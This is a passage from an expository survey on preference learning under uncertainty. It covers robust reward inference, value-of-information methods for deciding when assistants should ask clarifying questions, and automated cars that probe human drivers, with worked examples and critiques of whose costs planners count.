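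Methods that rule hypotheses out completely are more fragile. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a method that discards every reward function that disagrees with any answer, so one false answer eliminates the true reward function for good. The robust version collects answers in batches and keeps only the reward functions that agree with enough answers in each batch. With batches of ten and an allowance of 30% for errors, a reward function must agree with at least seven answers to survive. The true one is lost only if some batch contains more than three false answers.

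Xie and colleagues used a computer program to play the person and flipped up to 30% of its answers. On a walking task, a planner that used the true reward scored 473. With no flipped answers, their method scored 459 and a standard method scored 444. With 30% flipped, their method scored 417 and the standard method scored 277.

Real mistakes would be harder to handle than the simulated ones, because the program flipped a fixed share of the answers in each batch and the main tests set the allowance to exactly that share. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches would contain more than the two errors that a 20% allowance covers. A larger allowance would help, and it did little harm in the one task where Xie and colleagues tried it, but they expect it to require more questions in general because each batch would rule out less. The program also chose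 at random which answers to flip, whereas people make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, and a person with a consistent bias may give the same kind of wrong answer throughout.

### What more questions cannot settle

Every query in these methods tests between hypotheses that the designer has supplied. If a passenger's comfort depends on whether the car smells of air freshener, but the taxi's hypotheses cover only speed and smoothness, the taxi won't discover this however well it chooses its questions. The passenger's answers will look noisy, or the taxi will attribute them to the wrong feature. More flexible models help with part of this problem. Park and Collins, for example, let the value of an outcome depend on its features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, but the designer still has to supply the relevant features. The formulas also assume that the wording of a question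 doesn't affect the answer.

Some people have no fixed preference to find. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for home assistants, distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data from variation in the person. If an assistant predicts that someone is equally likely to choose either of two options, the cause could be missing data or variation. If data is missing, the assistant should ask. If the person varies, An and colleagues suggest that the assistant could alternate between acceptable options, choose the one that is easiest to undo, or ask only when the consequences are serious.

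Information gain makes this distinction only if the machine's hypotheses allow for variation. Suppose a passenger picks each road half the time, but the taxi's hypotheses include only the original two types. After four answers that alternate between the roads, its belief is back at 50%, and the expected gain from the same stark question is again 0.72 bits. The taxi could keep asking indefinitely. If we add a third type, a passenger who picks each road half the time, and give each type a starting probability of one third, the same four answers raise the probability of the third type to 94%, and the expected gain from asking again falls to 0.04 bits.

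Even then, the taxi might be giving up too soon. A passenger who wants a smooth ride only when reading would seem just as changeable to a taxi that didn't notice the book. An and colleagues propose asking about the situation in such cases. Their example is an assistant that knows someone's general preference about window blinds but asks whether they are working on a screen.

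## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait

An assistant that controls window blinds can ask whether somebody is working on a screen. On a dark evening it would close the blinds whatever the answer, so the question would only interrupt them. Methods that pick the most informative query assume that the machine will ask something. It can also act on its best guess, or wait, because the person's next action may answer the question or because there is other work to do in the meantime.

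### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from an answer, before subtracting the cost of getting it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for a question as

value = average over the possible answers of (the best expected outcome given that answer) − the best expected outcome now

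Their example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the answer about the table is more useful, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

The expected value of an answer is never negative, because a machine can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero when the same action is best after every possible answer.

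Suppose a user asks an assistant to book dinner at a restaurant with two branches, and the assistant thinks they mean branch A with probability 0.7. The right booking is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one −20. Tables are filling up quickly, so the assistant has to book one or the other. Booking A now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. An answer that is certain to be right raises the expected value to 10, so asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 9. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because the user also mixes up the branches, following it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is 6 more than booking A without asking.

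If the answer is right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing. Hearing "B" would lower the assistant's belief in A from 70% to 50%, which gives it no reason to switch. The answer still carries about 0.10 bits of information, so a machine that maximised information gain and ignored the burden of asking would ask. The value of asking also depends on the assistant's other options. If it could make no booking, at a value of 0, the same answer would be worth 2.1, because the assistant could book A on hearing "A" and book nothing on hearing "B".

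Now suppose the user reads the confirmation and can fix a wrong booking completely, but the time and annoyance reduce the value of the outcome by 2. Booking A at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Even if a question would reveal for certain which booking the user wants, asking it is better only if the interruption reduces the value by less than 0.6. Asking takes up the user's time every time, while a correction is needed only 30% of the time. This reasoning fails if the user doesn't notice the mistake, or if the harm is irreversible.

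The assistant calculates the value of a question from its own belief, so overconfidence makes it undervalue questions. If it wrongly puts the probability of A at 99%, it will value a perfect answer at 0.3 instead of 9. A certainty-equivalent assistant would value every question at zero.

Some systems decide whether to ask by weighing only their uncertainty against a penalty for interrupting. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that asks when the entropy of its belief about the dish exceeds this penalty, scaled for the number of possible dishes. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from pestering its partner. Under this rule, the robot could ask whether the pasta should have red or white sauce before anybody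 has boiled the water, although both dishes need boiling water and the person may reveal the answer in the meantime by reaching for a tomato.

The calculation dates back at least to Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Pranav M R and colleagues trace its use with computer users to Horvitz's 1999 principles for "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz wanted software to weigh the costs and benefits of a dialogue before starting one. In 2002 Boutilier treated preference elicitation as a partially observed decision problem in which the hidden state is what the person values, each query has a cost, and its answer improves later decisions. This gives the Bellman equation of dual control, with questions among the inputs. In a related branch of reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward for an action only if it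 incurs a query cost, so it has to decide when the feedback is worth that cost.

### An assistant that prices its questions

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues applied the calculation to language models. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. In their question-answering test, a language model reads an ambiguous request, proposes five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. The method rescales these ratings to add up to one and uses them as the belief state.

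The model then drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each of the five intents would give, updates the belief, writes the response it would then make, and scores that response against the possible intents. REVOIR subtracts a penalty for the messages and asks the best question only if doing so scores higher than responding at once. Where the user can correct a response, it also simulates the correction. It sets the probability of a correction to one minus its belief in the most likely intent, so a 70% belief gives a 30% chance of correction, as in the restaurant example.

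The researchers also built a version that scores only its own certainty. With that reward, and leaving costs aside, the value of information becomes information gain, so comparing the two versions shows what the task reward adds. The requests were factual questions with several readings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists in several versions. One language model played the user and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the tightest and loosest limits on message length:

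| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tight | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, tight | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, loose | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. The scores are close. At its best setting with corrections, the information-gain version scored slightly higher (0.577 against 0.569), but it needed 6.9 exchanges to REVOIR's 3.6. Under the loose limit, REVOIR went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 once users could correct it, while the number asked by the information-gain version barely changed. Most of the benefit of asking came from the early questions. Without corrections, the first two raised the score by 0.042 and the next three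 or four by only 0.016.

The second test was a simulated kitchen where an assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

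More reasoning was not a substitute for the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard prompt that lets a model reason before each step, and raised its reasoning effort through five levels. Correctness improved only slightly and unevenly, and the model asked very few questions above the "low" setting. The researchers think it spent the extra reasoning on improving its answer to the question as it had understood it.

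Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered the question about Santa by listing five actors from five versions of the story. With some reasoning switched on, direct answers like this outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the grading did not penalise length. Covering every reading can be sensible when there are few readings and the extra text is not a burden. But an assistant that books a table or deletes a file usually can't act on every reading.

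### When several agents share one person

REVOIR weighs one assistant's question against one user's time. Many people now run several agents at once, so the agents' questions compete for the user's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a customer can combine two discounts.

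In a model published in October 2026, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search existing records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits for the answer. The person is available in each period with probability a, and then answers at most one question. The model has four costs: w for each period a task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for notifying the person, and η for the person's time in answering. If an agent finds the information before the person answers, it withdraws its question, which avoids η but not κ, because the person has already been notified.

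An agent with no other work left needs to count only its failed searches. Each failure makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, and at some number of failures the agent should ask. After asking, it should go on searching while the person is away as long as

q × (η + w ÷ a) > c

where q is the probability that the next search succeeds. A success saves the person's effort, η, and an average wait of 1 ÷ a periods. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. Whatever the notification costs, an agent with a question pending stops searching after five failures.

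Having other work to do can make an agent ask sooner. If it has nothing else to do, it loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may as well check the records first. If it has other work, it can ask straight away and do that work while it waits, whereas searching the records would delay the work. In a worked example, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer under the best plan from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

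Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on a question's own task can always identify which question the person should answer first. They show why with three tasks. The penalty for delay is 4 per period for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the answer for A, 10% for B and 0% for C. The person is always available.

With only A and B, answering A first gives an expected total cost of 6.10, and answering B first gives 6.135. Adding C makes it better to answer B first, with a cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for A first. A and B haven't changed, but C makes the person's next free moment more valuable. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both need the person afterwards, one after the other. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

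For every pair of tasks, the proposed controller calculates how much more the two cost when they share one person's attention than when each has its own person. If two tasks can only wait for a person who is available half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, the second task waits an extra two periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. The controller estimates the total future cost by adding these extra costs to the costs of the separate tasks.

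In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy based on this estimate cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible policy, and 1.87% more in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task and 29% less than searching once before asking. A version that ignored the sharing did nearly as well with few tasks, but with 48 tasks, using the prices cut the cost by 12%.

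The researchers also ran the policy with language-model agents that chose suppliers, while a script played the person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, using the prices saved 11% on average. Results varied too much between runs for ten runs alone to establish this figure, but the model predicted a similar saving of 9%. When the person was always available, the prices made little or no difference.

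### Questions that come too late

In this model an agent loses only time by waiting for an answer, because it never acts on a guess. Real agents do, and Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when the missing information arrives after they have started. They removed a detail from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

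| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Data source, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

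In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal late was little better than never learning it, because everything the agent had done depended on it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but late information still helped in their own code-repair tasks, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. The samples are also small, with 18 combinations of task and model behind the first row. In a third set of tasks, simulating office work, the agents failed so often that timing hardly mattered.

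In 300 further runs on the office tasks, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal by the standard in the table's first row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of runs, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

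Asking too early wastes the person's attention when the agent could have found the answer itself. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the policy that always asks and never searches incurred a 60% higher loss than the optimal policy when the person was available a quarter of the time, but only a 6% higher loss when the person was always available.

### How people decide, and how long they will answer

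People face the same choice when somebody gives them an unclear instruction. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as being a bartender whose customer wants to know what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only soft drinks or only cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. Not knowing the customer's taste made participants more likely to ask if the list was long, and more likely to read out the whole list if it was short, much as Gemini did with the actors.

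Their model of this behaviour uses expected regret, which is how much the best available action is likely to lose compared with acting on full information. It equals the value of a perfect answer. In the restaurant example, booking A when the user wants B loses 30 compared with the right booking, and 0.3 × 30 = 9. The probability of asking is

P(ask) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

where c is the level of regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or act, and τ is how sharply they respond to it. With the fitted values, the formula gives about a 62% chance of a question when the list is long and the customer's taste unknown, 49% when the list is long and the taste almost certain, and 44% when the list is short. The model reproduced the share of questions well, but it missed other patterns, such as a tendency to pick whichever category the story mentioned last.

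A second experiment, with 120 people, compared minor mistakes, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, with serious ones, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, although this effect was much smaller than that of being unsure at all. When there were three possible readings instead of two, they were less willing to act but no more willing to ask. So people seem to follow the value of information only roughly. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the downsides of asking, which in real life include looking incompetent in front of a superior.

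There is less evidence on how questions burden the people who answer them. Gulati and colleagues cite two studies of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that the effect of an interruption depends on when in a task it comes. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that interrupted people worked faster but under more stress. Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, cite Racca and colleagues, who argue that robots which choose questions for efficient learning can tire their teachers with hard questions and constant changes of subject.

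Fatigue also shows in how soon people stop answering. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people describe a target picture to an assistant, which asked up to 15 questions before producing its own version. Participants could stop at any time and could earn a bonus for good results. The median participant answered three questions per picture, and the average was just under four.

For half the pictures, people used an assistant trained to ask about details that simulated users had left out. With this assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got pictures closer to the target. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so the drop in questions overstates the effort saved. In tests with simulated users, training raised the share of missing details the assistant recovered from 28% to 78% when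 it had to ask one question per detail. Training did not teach it when to stop, however. When it could choose, it usually asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

All these methods need a penalty for asking a question, and the designer usually makes up the number. *Value of Information* (2026), a framework for language-model agents, gives every question the same penalty and calls modelling people's mental load an open problem. In the question-answering test, REVOIR applies no penalty to a message within its word limit, which helps explain why it asked five or six questions where real people answered three or four.

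Misjudging how much a question burdens the user matters little when the stakes are high. If nobody can change the restaurant booking, the assistant should ask first, even if the burden of a question is 5 rather than 0.5. When mistakes are easy to fix, small differences can change the decision, but a single error does little harm. An assistant that puts the burden of a perfect question at 0.5 when it is 0.7 loses 0.1 by asking. The error does more harm if the assistant repeats it on every small request and the user stops reading its questions, including the important ones.

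Simulated users are another weak point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read recorded conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected. Real users would probably have accepted more of the rejected answers, which would make acting at once more attractive than the simulation suggests. Simulated users can also be too patient. The "impatient" ones that Pranav M R and colleagues used in training answered about two thirds of the questions they were offered, while real participants answered about a quarter. REVOIR performed well when a simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", but it has not yet been tested with real users.

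The last difficulty is that most of these methods, like those for choosing queries, look only one question ahead. Vats and colleagues partly address this with a planner for a robot that packs objects from a conveyor belt. Before the robot asks about a preference, the planner estimates how much the answer would reduce the total cost, including the person's effort, over all the remaining tasks. It cut that cost by 12% to 20% in simulation and 23% on a real robot, compared with the best alternative. But it still considers only one preference question at a time.

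A planner that looks only one question ahead fails when two answers are useful only together. Suppose an assistant could book a non-refundable seaside holiday. The booking is worth 10 if the user is free that week and also wants to go to the sea, and −20 otherwise. Each condition independently holds with probability one half, and not booking is worth 0. If the assistant asks about one condition and the answer is "yes", booking is still worth only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it wouldn't book whatever the answer. Each question alone has no value, so the planner never asks.

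Yet asking one question, and the second only after a "yes", leads to a good booking a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 2.5. If each question reduces the value by 0.5, the plan loses 0.75 on average and comes out 1.75 ahead. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would have found this plan, since the first answer removes a full bit of uncertainty. An assistant that compares both measures, or that tries out pairs of questions before giving up, could avoid this mistake. So could one that combined the two questions: "Are you free that week, and would you like to go to the sea?"

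## Learning from how people react to a machine's moves

An assistant can ask its user what they want, but an automated car can't ask the driver in the next lane whether they will make room. To find out, it can watch how they drive, or it can make a move and see how they react. Such a move works like a question, except that the other driver doesn't know they are being asked, can't decline, and may have to brake in response.

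### Edging towards another driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a simulated car that makes such moves to find out whether a human driver is attentive or distracted. At each step the car maximises

H(belief now) − H(belief next) + λ × reward for driving well

H is entropy, so the first two terms are the information gain. The last term covers the car's ordinary aims, including avoiding collisions. This is explicit dual control. The researchers chose the weight λ by experiment.

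To predict reactions, the car needs a model of each type of driver. The researchers learned a general model from people's driving in a simulator, then made a distracted version by reducing the weight it puts on avoiding other cars. They assumed the driver knows the car's next few moves and responds in their own best interest. The car then looks for moves that the two types would respond to differently. In three test scenarios, this led it to edge into the driver's lane, brake in front of them, and creep into an intersection.

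Suppose that when a car edges over, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the car stays in its lane, the figures are 10% and 5%. If both types of driver are equally likely at first, edging over yields about 0.40 bits of information about which type the driver is, and staying in lane yields less than 0.01. But edging over also makes the other driver brake 55% of the time instead of 7.5%. The information comes from their braking, so a car that maximises information will favour moves that provoke strong reactions.

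Eight people aged 21 to 26 tested the car in a driving simulator, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified whether they were distracted more accurately than a car that only watched. It also acted on what it learned, moving back to its own lane, braking less, or backing out of the intersection when drivers were distracted. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they warned that some might react badly.

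### Planning for what a reaction will reveal

Hu and Fisac use implicit dual control, which needs no hand-set weight. In their highway example, an automated car tries to overtake a human driver but can't directly observe how focused the driver is or whether the driver prefers the left or right lane. Only a focused driver makes room for a merging car.

Every 0.2 seconds, the car updates its belief about these traits using Bayes' rule and the noisily rational model of choice. The exact update has no simple formula, so Hu and Fisac approximate the possible actions of each type of driver with a normal distribution centred on that type's best action.

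The car then builds a scenario tree of possible futures. Each branch combines a type of driver with a reaction, and has its own belief state, updated for what the car would have seen by then. The reactions and the probabilities of the branches depend on the car's planned moves. The car learns little from a move that would draw the same reaction from every type of driver, so it has to keep hedging. If the reactions would differ, the car can plan a different continuation for each, which makes the informative move more attractive even without an added reward for gathering information.

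The tree grows exponentially, so a six-step plan with four branches at every step would have 4,096 endings. Hu and Fisac therefore let the tree branch for only the first few steps, two in their illustration, and then extend each scenario without branching for four "exploitation" steps. With four branches per step, that leaves 16 endings. The exploitation steps use what the car would have learned by then but don't rely on it learning more. The car carries out only the first move of the plan, observes the result and builds a new tree.

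### Five planners with simulated people

Hu and Fisac compared this planner with four others that used the same cost function and inferred the driver's traits in the same way. The table gives the average computing time for each step:

| Planner | How it handles uncertainty about people | One human | Three humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual | Plans for what reactions will reveal | 0.48 s | 4.03 s |
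| Explicit dual | Adds a bonus for information | 0.48 s | 4.17 s |
| Scenario tree without probing | Prepares for several types of person but doesn't plan to learn which is right | 0.18 s | 1.37 s |
| Certainty-equivalent | Acts on its best estimate | 0.33 s | 0.78 s |
| Strategy alignment | Infers which strategy the person is following and matches it | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

They tuned each planner in several ways, some more cautious than others, and ran 100 trials for each tuning. The implicit dual planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even with its least cautious tuning. That rate would be far too high on a real road, but the planners that didn't probe had a worse trade-off between collisions and driving cost. The explicit dual planner could also keep collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher.

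Individual trials show what went wrong without probing. In one, the human driver's lane preference changed from right to left partway through. The implicit dual planner had approached along the middle of the road, where it could learn which lane the driver preferred and still have room to escape. It swerved clear, while the planners that didn't probe all hit the other car. In another trial, the implicit dual planner overtook in six seconds, while the strategy-alignment planner stayed behind for the full ten because it never learned that the driver was willing to make room.

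These results have two important limitations. Every person was simulated with the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used for its predictions, so the planner was tested only on types of behaviour its designers had thought of. The planner was also too slow for a car that acts every 0.2 seconds, because it took half a second to four seconds to make each decision.

### Probing with a safety filter

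Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) addressed both limitations and the collisions in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*. They added a safety filter, which replaces the planned action with a safe fallback when a collision is imminent. Emergency manoeuvres are abrupt and waste time, so the planner is also designed to avoid situations that would trigger them, an idea from *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021). The 2023 version also accounts for how the other driver reacts to probing.

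With the filter, the planner had no collisions in 50 trials on a simulated highway or in 50 at an intersection. Its average cost was 19% lower on the highway and 25% lower at the intersection than that of an unfiltered version tuned to be as safe as possible. The simulated people now followed a program that was not among the planner's hypotheses.

In another test, the researchers replaced the simulated driver with 50 recordings of real vehicles. A recording can't react, so the car was in effect dealing with a driver who ignored it. Every planner had a filter, and none had a collision. The average cost was 1.09 for the planner that anticipated the filter, 1.35 for the ordinary implicit dual planner, 1.57 for the explicit one, and between 1.81 and 1.89 for the three that didn't probe. The gap between the implicit and explicit planners was not statistically significant.

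Hu and colleagues also ran the planner on one-tenth-scale physical cars, where each planning cycle took less than 0.1 seconds. Each of five planners made five attempts to overtake a second car, and all 25 were safe. In a representative trial, the full planner overtook almost as cleanly as one that received the other car's plans by radio. A version that learned only passively never overtook, and one that probed without anticipating the filter got so close to the other car that it triggered an emergency manoeuvre and wobbled. A program drove the second car, and the researchers left tests with human participants for later.

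### Why the machine has to come close

The second car could make room only once the first had come within a set distance, so the first had to come that close to learn whether the second was willing. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this problem in a simulation of a robot and a person sharing a space. The person walked towards a goal and veered away from the robot, more strongly the closer it came. A safety controller was designed to keep the two a minimum distance apart.

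One robot headed for its own goal, a second sought out situations where its predictions were uncertain, and a third avoided them. When the robots were unsure only about how the person moved on their own, all three learned equally well. When they were unsure about how the person reacted to a robot, the one that sought out uncertainty learned the best model. But it kept so close to the person that the safety controller intervened an average of 19.7 times in 100 time steps, compared with 6.3 times for the goal-directed robot and 0.9 for the one that avoided uncertainty.

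The avoiding robot is another case of incomplete learning. Because it moved away from the person, it no longer affected their path. It could therefore predict that path accurately, but it never learned how the person would react if it came near. Its model did worse than the others in new situations, despite its record of accurate predictions.

The safety controller made the exploring robot's model worse by keeping it away from the most informative positions. The effect disappeared when Pandya and Liu made the simulated person react more strongly to the robot at a distance, because the robot could then learn from reactions outside the minimum distance. This suggests that a machine could probe more gently by choosing signals that people notice from further away, such as a slight early change of course.

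In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a robot probe crowds to infer three personality traits from how people walked around it. Its objective combined exploring the area, avoiding collisions and gaining information about everyone in view. The robot headed for people it knew little about. In one simulation with a single person, the probing robot had 2,029 close encounters, compared with 82 for a robot that only watched, and its prediction error was about half as large. With 100 people, encounters were frequent even without probing, and probing reduced the error by only 13%.

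The same team ran two user studies with typical adults and used a computer game to test the method with autistic participants. They report that probing prompted behaviour that helped to estimate personality, and that the estimates differed between autistic and other participants. They recognise that gathering information can conflict with people's comfort, and suggest giving more weight to avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. This would make the robot pass by more often, but the objective has no term for comfort, so the right weights have to be guessed.

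### What a reaction is evidence of

When a driver brakes as a car edges over, the planner treats the braking as evidence of a lasting trait, such as attentiveness, that will also predict what the driver does next. That inference fails if the probe annoys the driver. Sadigh and colleagues give the example of a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive when probed, but their model rules this out by assuming that the trait stays fixed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), which also simulates cars probing drivers, likewise assumes that the human model doesn't change.

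In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption only partly. They let the hidden parameters drift over time, but the drift can't depend on anything the robot does, so their framework can't represent a robot making a driver impatient. They also derive a general formula for the value of informative actions, which works with many kinds of model and learning method, and apply it to settings with several agents.

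The problem is greater for machines that probe and influence people at the same time. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines the information bonus with a second aim, to steer the other driver towards safe, cooperative behaviour. In simulated merging and intersection scenarios, its car succeeded more often and finished sooner than cars using existing methods. But if the other driver yields, the car can't easily tell whether that driver was already cooperative or yielded under pressure.

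Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar concern about the person inside the car. A vehicle that can explain a manoeuvre or prepare its driver to take over influences the behaviour it uses to infer the driver's state. Feng argues that whether established findings about drivers' attention and trust still apply depends on how the vehicle obtained its observations.

Experiments can measure how much people's reactions depend on the car's behaviour. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people in a driving simulator met three kinds of automated car at an intersection. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. Data like these could replace some of the assumptions in the planners' driver models, although none of the three cars chose its moves to learn about drivers.

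### Whose cost the planner counts

Hu and Fisac's planner minimises the expected sum of penalties on the automated car's own driving, while trying to avoid a set of forbidden states such as collisions. In the 2023 version, the penalties are for straying from the car's intended path and speed and for steering or accelerating hard. The sum leaves out the other driver's fright, irritation and lost time, so if a probe makes that driver brake but the cars don't collide, the braking adds nothing to the sum.

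Suppose an automated car's planner assigns a penalty of 6 to the time lost following a slower driver, and a penalty of 1 to edging over to see whether the driver makes room. Half of drivers do, which removes the delay, and the car goes back to following the rest. Probing this way has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so the car probes. If crowding a driver puts a burden of 3 on that driver, the total for both is 7, which is worse than the 6 for staying behind. The planner would still probe, because it counts only the car's penalty. If it counted the driver's burden in full, it would probe only when that burden was below 2.

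One reply is that probing also protects the other driver. In Hu and Fisac's simulations, the planners that didn't probe had worse trade-offs between safety and cost, and a collision is far worse for the other driver than a moment's alarm. Never probing has drawbacks for others too. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the 2018 journal version of Sadigh's work, points out that cars that only stay out of people's way end up driving defensively and opaquely.

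This is a good argument for some probing, but it doesn't show that the planner chooses the right amount. The argument is also weaker once a car has a safety filter. In the test with recorded drivers, every planner had a filter and none had a collision, so the measured benefit of probing was that the automated car met its own objectives better. Probing may also have spared the other drivers some emergency manoeuvres, but the comparison did not measure the effects on them.

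A limit on risk doesn't solve this. Chakravarty and colleagues simulate many possible futures and require the average loss in the worst ones to stay below a threshold. With 100 simulations and a setting of 5%, for example, they would average the five worst. They describe this as keeping probes within human risk tolerance, but the designer sets the threshold in advance without measuring what a particular driver will tolerate. Below the threshold, the limit doesn't favor a gentle probe over a harsh one that reveals as much.

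Hu and Fisac say that their approach could be adapted to include altruism. The planner already estimates how much each type of driver values each situation, to predict what that driver will do. A designer could add these values to the planner's objective with some weight. But values that predict a driver's choices may be poor measures of distress, since a calm driver and a frightened one can brake in the same way.

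Asking people how they feel would give better evidence. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) tracked how safe drivers felt while they negotiated a merge with an automated car. One participant said the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt changes of speed. A car that edges over, waits for a reaction and pulls back could easily give the same impression. Researchers could record how safe drivers feel during probes of different strengths. Designers could then estimate how much each probe burdens the other driver and include that burden in the car's objective.

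## Keeping trials within safe limits

If an automated car's objective includes the burden on other drivers, the car will probe more gently, but it will still impose any burden that the expected benefit outweighs. A designer may not want to allow that trade for some harms. Suppose a taxi could learn something worth 10 on later rides by taking a corner so fast that its passenger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury. If the designer sets the penalty for an injury at 5,000, the expected harm is 5 and the taxi takes the corner fast. With a penalty of 20,000, the expected harm is 20 and the taxi slows down, but it would speed up again for a lesson worth 30. If the designer instead makes avoiding such a risk a constraint, the taxi must slow down however much it could learn.

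### Hard limits, probability limits and safety filters

A hard constraint starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. In *SHARP*, Hu and colleagues give an example with two cars on a highway. Their failure set contains every state in which the cars are less than 5.5 metres apart lengthwise and less than 2 metres apart sideways, and every state in which the automated car has left the road. A plan satisfies the constraint only if it avoids these states for every value of the unknowns that the designer considers possible.

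A probability limit is looser. It requires that

P(the system enters the failure set) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.1%. The designer has to decide what ε covers. If it applies to each trial separately, and the trials are independent, 1,000 trials at the limit have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The probability also comes from a model of how people behave, so as Hu and colleagues point out, safety can fail when somebody does something the model considers unlikely.

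A safety filter enforces a hard constraint one action at a time. It needs a safe set, which doesn't overlap the failure set, and a fallback policy that can keep the system inside the safe set whatever the person does. Before each action, the filter checks whether any human response could take the system out of the safe set. If so, it uses the fallback policy instead, and otherwise it leaves the planned action unchanged. The guarantee holds for any planner, including one that probes, but the filter doesn't assess whether a probe is worth making.

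### A detour with a way back

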